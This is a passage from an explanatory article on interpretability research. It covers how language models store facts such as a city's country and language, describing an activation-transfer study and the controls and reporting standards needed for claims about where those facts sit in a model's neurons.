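*Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the grid because its questions are about facts the model may have learned in training. In one example, the researchers took questions about who developed the software SLIB and what programming language it uses, and replaced SLIB with JDeveloper. They recorded how the replacement changed the model's state halfway through its layers in one question, added that change to its state for a different question about SLIB, and ran the remaining layers.

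They then compared the effect with that of actually replacing the name. They measured the shift in the log probability of one answer relative to another, here "Oracle Corporation" (JDeveloper's developer) relative to "Java" (its language). In the smallest Qwen model, predicting no shift gave an average error of 2.87 nats (units of natural logarithm). Using the change carried over from questions about the other relation gave an average error of 1.57 nats, which is 45% less. The reduction was 49% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 22% for a Gemma model with 2 billion. For the Gemma models, it rose to between 58% and 69% once the researchers restored the marker that normally opens a text.

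These figures don't show how much of the effect depends on the question, so Chen and colleagues split each shift into two parts. Suppose that replacing Paris with Madrid raises "Spain" relative to "Spanish" by 3 nats when the question is about the country and by 1 nat when it is about the language. The shared part is the average of the two, 2 nats towards "Spain" for both questions. The selective part is half the difference, 1 nat, which is added to the shared part for the country question and subtracted from it for the language question.

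For one-word answers, the selective part is the same as the interaction in the grid. If the model's final scores were exact sums of a term for the entity and a term for the question, the two shifts would be equal and the selective part would be zero. Such a model could still answer correctly. For example, if Madrid adds 2 to the scores of "Spain" and "Spanish", and the country question adds 2 to every country, then "Spain" scores 4, while "France" and "Spanish" score 2. In Chen and colleagues' first set of questions, the selective part made up 9% to 38% of the variance in the observed shifts, so most of the effect of changing an entity was the same for both questions.

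In the smallest models, the carried-over change reduced the error on the shared part by 34% to 62%, but it did not reliably reduce the error on the selective part, and in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model it increased that error by 11%. A second experiment gives more reason to think that the question itself contributes to the selective part. The researchers recorded the change in prompts such as "Tell me about X", which ask for no particular relation, and added it to both questions. This lowered the error on the selective part in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model, and did better than random changes. Since both questions received the same change, the difference in its effect must come from the questions.

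Two features of the study limit what it shows about relations. First, questions about different relations also differ in wording, so some of the selective part may be a response to words. Second, the researchers scored answers that the models were very unlikely to give. In the smallest models, the total probability of these answers was typically below 1 in 40,000.

For the Paris grid, the same procedure would record how the model's activations change when Madrid replaces Paris in questions about the country, add that change to the activations on a question about the language of Paris, and check whether the answer shifts toward "Spanish" as much as it does when the prompt names Madrid. Controls should include the change between two unrelated cities and a random vector of the same length.

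### What a report of the result has to state

The claim "Paris and its country are stored in different neurons" is too vague to check. One team could report that the information is in a few units and another that it is spread out, and both could be right because they used different facts, units or tests. The table lists what a report has to state, with an invented example for each item.

| Item | Example |
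|---|---|
| The facts and the prompts that test them | Country, language and continent of 40 cities, in four wordings, two of them held out |
| The kind of claim | Removing the neurons changes the answers |
| The units | MLP neurons of Llama-2-7B at the last token of the city's name |
| How many units, and out of how many | 200 per set, out of 352,256 |
| The procedure | Activations set to their average over other cities, compared with random sets from the same layers |

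A researcher may claim that the country can be read from some units, that changing those units changes the model's answer, or that editing certain weights changes the stored fact without disturbing others. Distinguishing these claims needs the most care, because evidence for one isn't evidence for another. For instance, a successful edit shows that changing some weights can produce a new answer, but the old answer may have come from other weights.

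Unit counts are comparable only if the units are of the same kind. A limit of 50 neurons is much tighter than a limit of 50 learned directions, because each direction can combine thousands of coordinates. To claim that the information is mainly in 200 neurons, a researcher also has to show that other sets of 200 do clearly worse, since the same information may be available in many places.

### Errors that would mislead

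If Barack Obama were the control for Paris, a neuron that responds to cities in general would look specific to Paris. The controls therefore have to be Madrid, Rome and other capitals, and ideally also Lyon, which shares Paris's country, language and continent.

Names that end in the same token can produce the opposite error. Atlético de Madrid and Madrid have the same top neuron in the map that Yona and colleagues made, so a researcher who used the club as a control for the city might conclude that the city's facts can't be isolated. Even when the last tokens differ, a neuron may be responding to the word instead of the city, since one that detects the letters "Paris" would also separate Paris from Madrid. One check is to refer to Paris as "the City of Light", which has no word in common with its name.

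Separate neurons can look shared when one attribute follows from another, but removing each set in turn gives a clue. If the model works out the continent of Paris from its country, removing the "country" neurons will harm both answers, while removing the "continent" neurons should leave the country answer intact. If the neurons were shared, removing either set would harm both answers.

A search may find no separate parts because it covered the wrong place in the model or used too few facts. Chen and colleagues calculated that, with their 31 to 35 groups of questions, a real effect would have to appear in about 71% to 80% of groups for their tests to detect it four times out of five. A researcher can check a search by training an invented fact into a known set of neurons and seeing whether the search finds them. Failing to find separate parts for Paris and "country" is some evidence against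 separate parts of the kind the search can detect, but only if the search passes this check.
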